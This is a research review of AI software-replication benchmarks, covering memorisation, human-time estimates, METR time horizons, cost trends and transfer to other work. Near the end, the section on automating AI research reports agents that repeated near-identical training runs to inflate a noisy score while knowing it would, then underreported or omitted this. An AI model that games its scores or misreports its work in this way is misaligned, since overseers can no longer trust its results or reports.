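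Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for code that a model had memorised and rewritten. They gave four open models the first line of a function from the models' training data and the code just before it, and asked for the rest. An agent ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs and compared the outputs. To exclude functions that any competent model could guess, the researchers gave the same prompt to a closely related model that hadn't trained on that code, usually an earlier version. A function counted as memorised only if the trained model reproduced its behaviour and the related model didn't.

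By this measure, the models had memorised 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions in a form that a text comparison would miss. Comparing the text alone missed more than 90% of the functions the researchers found by running the code. A check for copied text can therefore clear a program that the model partly remembers. Searching for distinctive names has the same weakness, because a model can reproduce a program's structure under new names. *DatalogBench* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own check.

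These rates are too low to explain a whole replica. The researchers found that the models had copied another 0.3% to 1.0% of functions almost word for word. Even at the top of both ranges, only about six functions would come from memory in a program with 133, the median for the originals that Opus 4.7 replicated well.

But this may be an underestimate for the best models and the best-known programs. The larger of two related models memorised 20% to 70% more than the smaller one, and the leading commercial models are probably larger still. Memorisation was also more common where the training data held many variants of the same logic, as it must for popular tools that people have often copied and adapted. On the other hand, an agent with black-box access isn't given the opening lines of each function, which help a model reproduce the rest.

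A total score can't show whether an agent rebuilt a program or remembered it. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) makes this point about models that turn machine code back into readable source. Good analysis and good memory would both produce correct code, and memory contributes most where the input is hardest to analyse. Replication probably has the same problem with obscure behaviour, since an agent that reproduces an undocumented option may have found it through careful probing or remembered it.

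### Why remembered code may not be enough

Vetto argues that a model that has seen a program's code may still be unable to reconstruct that code from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned a fact in one direction can't state it in the other. For example, a model may be able to name a celebrity's mother but not be able to name the celebrity when given the mother's name.

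The comparison is weaker than it looks because the agent often knows which program it is replicating. It can use the name to recall the code, the same direction as in training, where a project's name usually appears alongside its source.

Li and colleagues' translation experiment gives a better reason to doubt that remembering a program's source code is enough to replicate it. The agents had the source code and still passed only 15.3% of the tests on the largest projects. Perfect recall would have given them no more information. Newer models do better on similar tasks, but they still have to fit thousands of pieces together, make them compile and check the result. A model that remembers the wrong version of a program, or mixes up two versions, also has to find the errors this causes.

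Memory alone is unlikely to explain a perfect replica of a large program. But it could supply a few details that the agent would never have discovered, and because full resolution can depend on a single test, those details could turn a failure into a success.

### Programs that no model has seen

MirrorCode's three private programs guard against training on the tasks, but not against a model recalling the original code. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's programs as open source, so the private programs' code may also be in a model's training data, even if no one intended it.

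To rule out memorization, an evaluator needs programs whose code was not available when the model was trained. A company could use its own unpublished software, but outsiders couldn't check the result. Programs published after training ended are easier to share. If a model did as well on these as on older programs of similar size and type, memorization could not be helping much.

Such a test has to be repeated with fresh programs, because the next model will have trained on the previous ones. ProgramBench's method makes this affordable, since preparing a program and its tests takes no more than $9 in model costs. But the old and new programs would have to be matched carefully, because AI now writes much of the new code, and a model may be better at replicating programs that another model wrote.

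Evaluators could also alter a well-known program and see which version the agent reproduces. Chang and Khan (2026) did this in *Trace2ST* with small programs for industrial controllers, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. Claude saw only a recording of each program's inputs and outputs. They secretly changed some published programs but kept their names. The replicas matched the changed versions more closely than the published ones, with agreement scores of 0.981 and 0.409 respectively.

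Claude's mistakes in the main experiment also suggest that it wasn't relying on memory. Most of them involved behaviour that the recording never showed, which a model that had memorised the program would have reproduced anyway. For 31 programs with such mistakes, a second recording that covered more of the behaviour raised agreement on new inputs from 0.80 to 0.98. However, these were simple programs, such as a traffic-light controller, and their code is probably much rarer in training data than SQLite's.

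The same test would work on open-source command-line programs. An evaluator could change `cal` so that it switches to the Gregorian calendar in September 1753 instead of September 1752, update the manual to match, and recompile the program. An agent that ran `cal 9 1753` would see that eleven days were missing. If its replica still left eleven days out of September 1752, the agent must have been working from memory.

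## Human working time, cost and the pace of progress

Few people know how big a program gotree is, so reports of a successful replica usually add how long a person would need to write it. In July 2026, Import AI ran the headline that AIs "complete week-long programming tasks". An agent did build a near-perfect replica of gotree, but the time a person would need is Epoch AI's estimate.

### The estimate for gotree

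Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. The agent took 14 hours, so it was between 6 and 49 times faster. The gap is wider in calendar time, because the agent doesn't stop at night. Two weeks contain 336 hours and seventeen weeks contain 2,856, so the agent was 24 to 204 times faster from start to finish. The agent's work cost $251. To match that, the engineer would have to work for $3.14 an hour if the job took 2 weeks, or 37 cents an hour if it took 17.

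Epoch AI introduces the range with "We believe" and doesn't present it as a measurement. It is a judgement by people who know the benchmark well.

An engineer who rebuilt gotree in 80 hours would have about two hours for each of its 40 or so commands, including the time to work out what each one does. If the replica had as many lines as the original, about 16,000, the engineer would have to write 200 lines an hour. With 680 hours, the engineer would have 17 hours per command and could write about 24 lines an hour. The range is so wide because the time needed depends on whether the engineer already knows the file formats that biologists use, how much shorter a fresh version could be, and how accurate it has to be. The last few of the 2,001 tests could take as long as the first thousand.

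Epoch AI estimates in its newsletter that the hardest programs in MirrorCode would take "weeks to months" of human work. Agents had failed on many of these programs, so the longest estimates probably describe work that no agent had completed.

Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 49 times also compares the agent with an engineer who has no AI help. Few companies would do the job that way in 2026, so the agent's advantage over an engineer who uses AI is smaller.

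### Has anyone timed a person?

Critics of both benchmarks object that nobody has timed people on these tasks. One, in an online discussion of ProgramBench, guessed that doing so would cost billions of dollars, which is surely too high. If an engineer spent 680 hours on each of the 200 programs at $100 an hour, the total would be $13.6 million. FFmpeg would take far longer than 680 hours, but most of the programs are shorter than gotree. Timing three engineers on gotree alone would take at most 2,040 hours, or about one person's working year.

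The lack of timings led to an argument about `cal`, the calendar program. A critic called it routine and expected most second-year students to be able to write a perfectly good version. One of MirrorCode's developers doubted this, and would bet against the average computer science student passing all 1,365 of MirrorCode's tests for `cal` in three days of full-time work, with no AI and only the programming language's standard library. The critic replied that the claim had never included a time limit, and that students would need some time to learn how dates work but no great programming expertise.

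The critic was talking about skill, while the developer was talking about time. An estimate in hours doesn't show how difficult a task is, because an easy task can also take a long time. Ten students working three days each, 240 hours in total, could settle the developer's bet.

Estimates of how long people need for long tasks can be badly wrong. Another benchmark, made up of machine-learning problems, used a language model to estimate the human times. When its author recalibrated these using personal estimates for three of the tasks, the length of task that AI models could apparently handle fell by a factor of about three to eight. The author thought the language model overestimated most on work lasting weeks or months, because a person with that much time can find shortcuts. There is no evidence that Epoch AI made the same mistake. But if even its lowest figure for gotree were too high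 by that factor, the job would take a person 10 to 27 hours, which is not much different from the agent's 14.

### METR's time horizon

METR, which helped to develop MirrorCode, measures AI ability in human time more systematically. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and has the model attempt the same tasks. The model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the human time at which the success rate is 50%.

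METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one working week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

Progress has been faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, a full working week. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for Opus 4.5, a model two and a half months older.

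These figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR acknowledged that few tasks were too hard for the newest models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds much longer tasks. But Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the newest horizon has the same main weakness as the gotree figure.

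The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between two people. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to its more capable testers, which could bias the trend by making those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer.

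Equal multiples of human time don't always mean equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares human time with difficulty for AI, using results from 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. A model can therefore progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

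### Why gotree is so far above the horizon

Opus 4.6 replicated gotree for MirrorCode's first results in April, before Opus 4.7 did it for $251, so Epoch AI's estimate of human working time can be compared with METR's time horizon for the same model. Epoch AI's estimate for gotree is 7 to 57 times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The two ranges don't overlap, since METR's confidence interval ends at 66 hours and Epoch AI's range starts at 80.

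Both could still be right, because a 50% horizon describes average performance on tasks of a given length, and a model will succeed on some much longer tasks. Gotree is also well known because agents managed to replicate it.

Replication also suits agents better than most work of the same length. A commenter on METR's method argued that a 16-hour task is basically two 8-hour tasks joined. Epoch AI estimates that gotree's commands would take a person 2 to 17 hours each, so many of them may be within a 12-hour horizon. Suppose an agent had a 50% chance of getting each of 40 commands right. With one try at each and no way to check, it would have less than one chance in a trillion of getting them all right. MirrorCode's example tests let the agent find which commands are wrong and try again, so its chance of finishing is far higher. An engineer could do the same, but would still need the hours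 to write all the code.

METR had hoped that MirrorCode would supply longer tasks for measuring the time horizon. One of its researchers wrote in April that the tasks were less representative of METR's existing set than hoped, and that models already seemed to have solved a good part of the benchmark during its development. The estimate that gotree would take a human weeks therefore applies to replication, and plotting it on METR's chart would be misleading.

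### MirrorCode scores over time

Epoch AI says that the leading models of mid-2025 would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode. The other scores in this table are for particular models:

| Model | Set-up | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading models of mid-2025 | Paper, all 25 programs | About 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, June 2026 | Paper, all 25 programs | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, June 2026 | Paper, all 25 programs | 44% |
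| Claude Opus 4.7, June 2026 | Paper, all 25 programs | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 (unconfirmed) | Leaderboard, 15 larger programs | About 62% |

The best score on the full set nearly doubled in a year. The last row averages the unconfirmed figures for Fable 5, 64% in the widely used languages and 61% in Ada. Its improvement over Opus 4.7 appears larger than the difference between their scores, because Fable 5's figures are for the leaderboard's harder programs. If Opus 4.7 always solved the small programs, its 56% on the full set is equivalent to about 27% on the harder ones. On the same assumption, Fable 5 would score about 77% on the full set. Some of the improvement could come from the leaderboard's larger token limit for medium-sized programs.

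### ProgramBench scores over time

ProgramBench has only existed since May 2026, but its scores have risen faster. This table shows how many of the 200 programs each model fully resolved:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Fully resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 |
| 12 May | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 1 (0.5%) |
| June | Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering | 4 (2%) |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 9 (4.5%) |
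| September | Claude Fable 5.1, with fallback models | 14 (7%) |
| November | GPT-6 Astra | 11 (5.5%) |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 38 (19%) |

The number of almost resolved programs rose from 6 for Opus 4.7 to 27 for GPT-5.5 in May, and to 127 for Fable 5.2 in November. From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2, the share almost resolved rose from 3% to 63.5%, and the share fully resolved rose from 0% to 19%. Comparing Opus 4.7's 3% at launch with Vals AI's 19% for Fable 5.2 would wrongly suggest a sixfold improvement in six months, because the 3% is the share almost resolved and the 19% is the share fully resolved.

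The June and September figures come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The 7% for Fable 5.1 has a margin of 1.81 points, which is the standard error for 14 successes in 200 attempts.

Fable 5.1's score, like Fable 5's, may depend on other models' work. Vals AI again used fallback models when Fable 5.1 refused a task, this time Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. On SRE Bench, another Vals AI benchmark, they helped with 74% of the tasks, and counting those tasks as failures would cut Fable 5.1's score from 22.9% to 10.7%. If ProgramBench triggered as many refusals, much of the 7% came from Opus 5, which had reportedly resolved nine programs in August.

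### How steady progress can look like a jump

Most of the rise in the average share of tests passed came before the number of perfect replicas moved much above zero. Chen and colleagues, who built MindForge, list an average of 51% for Opus 4.7. By June, Opus 4.8 averaged 79% to 88% in Anthropic's evaluation, on the programs Anthropic considered reliable, but it fully resolved only four programs in Vals AI's results. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 88% on Vals AI's leaderboard and fully resolved 38.

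A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that an agent's chance of failing each test halves every two months, and that the tests are independent. On a median-sized suite of 770 tests, its progress would look like this:

| Month | Average share of tests passed | Chance of a perfect replica |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.4% | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 21% |
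| 8 | 99.9% | 46% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 68% |

The agent improves at the same rate throughout. Someone who counted only perfect replicas would think it had made no progress for two months and then improved suddenly. The average rises by only a point and a half, so someone following it might conclude that progress had stalled. Real failures come in clusters, which makes the rise less regular, but the number of perfect replicas can still increase sharply without any sudden change in ability.

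### What caused the rise

Scores can rise because of better models, larger budgets, better scaffolds or training on the task itself. MirrorCode gives the clearest evidence for better models. Epoch AI has cost figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, which suggests that it ran older models on the benchmark. If the older models had the same scaffold and token limits as the new ones, neither the scaffold nor the token limits can explain the rise from about 30% to 56%.

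The ProgramBench scores are harder to interpret because the settings changed as well. The launch runs used the models' default settings, whereas Vals AI set the effort to maximum for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. GPT-5.5's results varied widely with the set-up. In the SpecFirst experiment, it almost resolved 3 programs as a single agent at high effort and 13 with a separate specification stage. In the May listing, it almost resolved 27 at extra-high effort. Part of the rise from 6 almost-resolved programs to 127 must therefore come from agents doing more work per task. Rerunning Opus 4.7 with the newest settings would show how large that part is.

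The effects of a better model and a larger budget can be hard to separate, even for one program. In April, Opus 4.6 failed to replicate Apple's configuration language pkl with a billion tokens, which cost $550. One of MirrorCode's developers thought more tokens might be enough. By June, Opus 4.7 had succeeded. If Epoch AI classes pkl as a medium-sized program, the limit was still a billion tokens and the better model probably made the difference. If it classes pkl as large, the new model may also have had a larger budget.

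Better scaffolds probably explain less of the rise among leading models. Program-Agent's staged workflow helped a small model far more than a stronger one, and MirrorCode uses a simple scaffold.

The effect of training on replication is the hardest to judge from outside AI companies, which could train their models on replication as MindForge did, but on a much larger scale. Vetto recommends replication tasks for reinforcement learning because their many automatic checks make it possible to reward partial progress.

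The timing suggests that training on similar tasks is a bigger concern for the later scores. ProgramBench came out in May, so a model released in November could have had months of training on tasks in the same format. Opus 4.7 came out before either benchmark was fully public, so its developers couldn't have copied ProgramBench's format. They could still have trained it on replication tasks of their own, since Mechanize had proposed the idea in June 2025.

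### What happened to costs

Newer models are not always cheaper to run. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. The cost of a run depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used. A newer model may use more tokens because it keeps working where an older one would have stopped.

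The cost per solved task is a better measure, because a failed attempt has little value even if it is cheap. If GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both scored 30%, Epoch AI's figure for the best models of their time, GPT-5.5 would cost about twice as much per solved task as GPT-5, instead of three times as much. Opus 4.7 would cost less than a fifth as much per solved task as Opus 4.1. If the older models scored lower, the comparison would favour the newer ones even more.

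Testing the models thoroughly is becoming expensive, however. At the pkl run's price per token, a MirrorCode attempt that used all 10 billion tokens would cost about $5,500. The leaderboard makes 90 attempts per model, so the maximum cost of evaluating one model would be almost $500,000. Actual costs should be much lower, because many agents finish or give up long before the limit.

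## How far success at replication carries over to other software work

Few companies pay programmers to copy an existing program down to its error messages, so replication scores matter mainly as evidence about other work. In an Epoch AI podcast recorded before MirrorCode came out, Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main engineer, said he hoped it would help show whether an AI system can build any piece of software if someone tells it very precisely what to do. That aim is narrow, because most programmers work from much vaguer instructions.

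### The case for general ability

An agent that replicates a large program needs skills that any large software project requires. To replicate gotree, one agent had to find a structure that could support more than 40 commands, trace wrong output back to its cause, and keep working for 14 hours while the scaffold compressed its history. Epoch AI expects this ability to carry over to code that models have never seen. Barnett and colleagues likewise expected practice at copying programs to teach models to recover from mistakes and persist with long projects. Measurements from MindForge give some support, since the trained model also improved on all seven other coding benchmarks that its developers tried.

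Results like these changed the forecasts of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, as he explained in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). He had seen agents complete work that he thought would take people months or years, including Carlini's C compiler and some early results from Epoch AI and METR. He had not expected this so soon, and took it as evidence that AI was more capable in general. This was one of several reasons he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031.

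In his own experiments, Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, and estimates that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one, the agents built a rival to a large closed-source program. He thought it beat or came close to the original in some respects but fell short in others. It also had bugs and missing features. He didn't name the program, so outsiders can't check the comparison. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance for the agents, and sometimes had to tell them to keep working.

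### The case that it overstates ability

Greenblatt also makes much of the argument for caution. His claim covers only software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, and he considers agents especially good at replication. For such tasks, he put the 50% time horizon in March at between a month and several years. He thinks this is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be about four times. He thinks the horizon for a typical task inside an AI company is only half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

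METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. With Greenblatt's ratios, that becomes 240 hours, or six working weeks, for easily checked software (a factor of 20), but only four to six hours for ordinary company tasks. These ratios are his judgements. Epoch AI's estimate for gotree is 7 to 57 times Opus 4.6's horizon, which is consistent with a factor of 20. But that estimate is also a judgement, and Greenblatt had already seen some of the results.

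In replication, the agent has a fixed goal, an original program it can query and, on some benchmarks, tests that show its progress. Adamczewski thinks this is why agents can work productively through many times more text than they can take in at once.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* doubted that the time horizon on these tasks is so long. The commenter thought the true horizon may be a few days or a week, and that agents do well partly because the work is easy to divide and delegate. Gotree fits this description because it has many separate commands.

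If agents replicate software well because the work is easy to check, they should do well on any software with good tests. If they do so because the work is easy to divide, they should still struggle with software whose parts depend closely on one another, however good the tests are. The replica of pkl, whose parts must all treat the language the same way, counts against the second explanation, though it is only one program. But Greenblatt thinks programs that run across many computers or rely heavily on clever algorithms are harder to build in small steps. Both explanations are probably partly right.

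### An agent can correct only the errors it detects

A simple model shows why checking could matter so much. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions in a project and gets ten wrong. It then checks its work in rounds, and each round finds and repairs 90% of the errors that the check can reveal. The table compares a check that can reveal every error with one that can reveal only half.

| Rounds of checking | Errors left, if the check can reveal all of them | Errors left, if it can reveal half |
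| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.005 |

The two agents are equally good at programming. If the errors are independent, the agent with the complete check has about a 99% chance of a perfect result after three rounds. The other has less than a 1% chance, and more rounds will not help.

In real projects, fixing one error can introduce another. Eventually, the fixes Carlini's agents made kept breaking features that had worked. An agent with good tests would at least discover that it had broken something.

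Access to the original program isn't enough for an agent to find its errors, either, because it has to think of an input for which the two programs behave differently. MirrorCode and ProgramBench differ in several ways, but Claude Opus 4.7 did far better on the one that showed it which tests it had failed, as this simple model predicts.

Greenblatt argues that agents do better on easily checked tasks because developers can train models on them and the agent can check its own work as it goes. He thinks performance drops most sharply from tasks the agent can check itself to tasks only a developer can grade, and less from there to tasks that are hard for anyone to grade. If he is right, the agent's ability to check its own work matters more than the training. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent the same task with and without a reliable check. The trials described next, on company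 code, changing requirements and office work, differ from replication in several ways, so they support his explanation only indirectly.

### Private company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks in private code licensed from companies, including an events app with more than 200,000 users and a consumer finance service. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task eight times, for 640 runs in total.

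In one task, a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rates, others want an outside tax service to calculate the tax from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers pay none regardless. The agent has to apply the right rule to each invoice and file each settled sale with the tax service. If the service rejects an address, the agent has to report it without delaying the invoice.

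The agent can run the software and see whether tax appears on an invoice, but it can tell whether the amount is right only if it has understood the rule. Its own tests may repeat any misunderstanding, as may have happened with the SQLite-like engine that produced "NULLhello". In replication, the agent could have entered the same invoice in the old program and compared the totals.

Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code did best in September 2026, succeeding in 38.8% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra followed with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%. Each combination made 80 runs, so Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 31 successes to 27. There were only ten tasks, so one task can change a score by ten percentage points, and the ranking of the top few could easily change with a different set of tasks.

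The best score shows that these agents often failed at work their customers might want them to do, but it doesn't prove that replication is easier. Fable 5.1 fully resolved only 7% of ProgramBench tasks, even with help from fallback models. However, each of those tasks requires building a whole program and may have thousands of tests, whereas fixing the tax rules changes part of an existing program. Comparing the difficulty of the two kinds of task would require knowing how long each takes a person.

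Passing the tests may not be enough for a company, either. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites METR's finding that many code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests were not good enough to merge into the project. A reviewer may reject a change because it is hard to maintain or doesn't fit the rest of the code, which the tests don't check.

### Requirements that keep changing

A reference program stays the same throughout a replication task, so the task doesn't test whether an agent's design would survive changing requirements. SlopCodeBench tests this directly. Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison leads the project, with support from the US government agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and from Snorkel AI.

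In Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, an agent builds a program from a written description and then extends its own code several times as new requirements arrive. The 36 problems have 196 stages in total, called checkpoints. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python code for text patterns. The agent later has to make the tool recognise the structure of the code, correct what it finds, and support six more languages. An agent whose first version treated code as plain text may have to rewrite much of the program.

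The agent sees examples in the description but no tests and no finished program. The scoring ignores minor differences such as spacing, so it is less strict than MirrorCode's exact-match rule.

Under the strictest scoring, a checkpoint counts only if the agent has solved it and all the earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra, at extra-high effort, scored highest, at 16.3%, or 32 of the 196 checkpoints. Its score rose to 31.6% when each checkpoint was judged on its own tests alone, and to 69.4% when only the core tests counted. The agent therefore usually got the main behaviour right but missed less obvious cases.

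The low strict score does not by itself show that the code decayed. An agent with an independent 31.6% chance of solving each of five checkpoints would average only 9% under the strict rule, even if its code never became harder to extend. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, at 16.3%, presumably because its successes were concentrated in the easier problems.

SlopCodeBench also measures the code itself. Its *erosion* score gives each function a value, which is the number of independent paths through it multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total value that comes from functions with more than ten paths. For example, a 100-line function with 16 paths contributes 160, and ten 16-line functions with four paths each contribute another 160 together. A program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

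GPT-6 Astra's best run had an erosion score of 0.559, meaning that complicated functions made up more than half of its total. This is consistent with ProgramBench's replicas, which have few, long functions. But the leaderboard doesn't show that tidier code led to more solved checkpoints. A GPT-6 Sol run had the highest erosion and the second-best strict score, 15.3%, while the run with the lowest erosion, by GPT-5.4, scored 9.2%. Newer models may just be better at working with untidy code.

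More effort brought little improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved 29 checkpoints at medium effort and 32 at extra-high effort, for nearly three times the cost. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each solved three or four fewer checkpoints at extra-high effort. The model above predicts this pattern for agents that can't detect their remaining errors, although differences this small could also be due to chance.

Scores on SlopCodeBench have improved unevenly. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 16 checkpoints and Opus 5.5 solved 28, but OpenAI's models improved less, from 29 with GPT-5.5 to 32 with GPT-6 Astra. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 fully resolved one program and GPT-6 Astra fully resolved eleven. The settings and scoring of the two benchmarks differ too much for a precise comparison of the trends.

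### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tried to automate some of its staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a November test of those two models and four others. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of AI capability, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

In an October round, Epoch AI gave six slightly older models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

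Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied an average of 65% of the items on a grading list. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. A manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement.

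In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code did what GPT-6 Astra told it to do, so no failing test revealed the mistake. An experienced researcher would probably have found so many empty answers suspicious. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from but still produced a cluttered chart.

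This is a small trial at one organisation, and many of the tasks involve little programming, so it shows more about office work than about software. The average also excludes a basic charting task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If the researchers keep removing tasks that models can do, the average may stay low while more of the staff's work becomes automated.

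AI is also improving at a wider range of digital work, though from a low level. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges rated Fable 5's work at least as good as that of paid freelancers on 15.8% of a benchmark's projects, which include architecture, video and web apps. The best agent reached 2.5% when the benchmark came out, though the newer agents also had better scaffolds. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that even a high score on this benchmark would not show that AI could do a whole job, because each project is well defined and fairly self-contained, and the same caution applies to replication.

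Progress on work that is hard to check could also be difficult to see. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that the underlying ability may build up for some time before users notice a difference. A model whose work meets 65% of Epoch AI's requirements saves less time than that figure implies, because someone still has to find and fix the faults. The benefit could grow quickly as the share of requirements met nears 100%, much as perfect replicas became common only after the average share of tests passed was already high.

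### Automating AI research

Some AI research closely resembles replication. For example, if a researcher has a slow but correct program for training a model, an agent can rewrite it for speed, run both versions on a small example and compare the results. Greenblatt expects AI to do well at this, at building well-specified internal tools, and at experiments with prompts or scaffolds where there is a good benchmark that takes few resources to run.

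Checking a change is much harder for a full-scale training run. Its effects on the model's behaviour may appear only after an expensive run, so the agent can't try thousands of versions. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean. When Greenblatt gave agents a research task that involved improving something already well optimised, he estimated that they made a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. They mainly struggled to find good ideas and choose between them.

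Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested research ability more formally. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way to train a language model, then compared the results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Once the researchers adjusted for the extra time its method took, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 had achieved none.

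These agents did have a score to guide them, but it varied by chance from run to run. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report. The agents could raise this score without improving their work, so it was no substitute for a program that gives the right answer every time.

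Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still failed to match its results, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. This version of the test uses only one paper, and other discoveries might be easier or harder to reproduce.

How much faster research would become depends on how much of it an agent can check. If easily checked programming took 30% of the time on a project and AI reduced this to almost nothing, the project would still take 70% as long, making it about 1.4 times as fast. If such programming took half the time, the project could at most go twice as fast. Greenblatt expects a moderate speed-up before other work becomes the bottleneck, although he is unsure how much research is easily checked. He also thinks that AI vastly better than people at easily checked tasks might find new ways to do research, such as relying on huge numbers of small experiments.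 Success at replication is good evidence for a moderate speed-up but very little evidence that AI might find such new methods.

### Companies whose products can be copied

There is little direct evidence on commercial software. The most relevant case is an unnamed closed-source program that Greenblatt's agents only partly matched. The benchmark replicas of Spotify and other online services left out payments, live data and multi-user features.

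The companies most exposed to competition from replicas are probably those that sell self-contained programs with easily compared output, such as file converters, though no study has measured this. A rival needs only a copy of the program to generate as many correct outputs as it wants for checking a replica. A payroll service is harder to copy because customers also pay for up-to-date tax rules and for someone to take responsibility for mistakes. An agent can't replicate a social network's main attraction, which is its users.

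Good manuals and public tests help both customers and anyone building a replacement. Cloudflare used some of Next.js's own tests to build vinext. A company could keep its tests private, and the low early scores on ProgramBench suggest that this would make copying harder but not prevent it, because a determined rival can write new tests by running the product.

A replica also falls behind when the original's developers release a new version. Its owner must then copy each change or develop the product independently. On SlopCodeBench, where agents must keep extending their own code, they have done much worse than their best replicas would suggest. Replication may therefore threaten a company with a rarely updated product more than one whose product changes every month. Even an imperfect replica could affect prices, since a customer who uses only a tenth of a program's features needs a substitute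 for only those.
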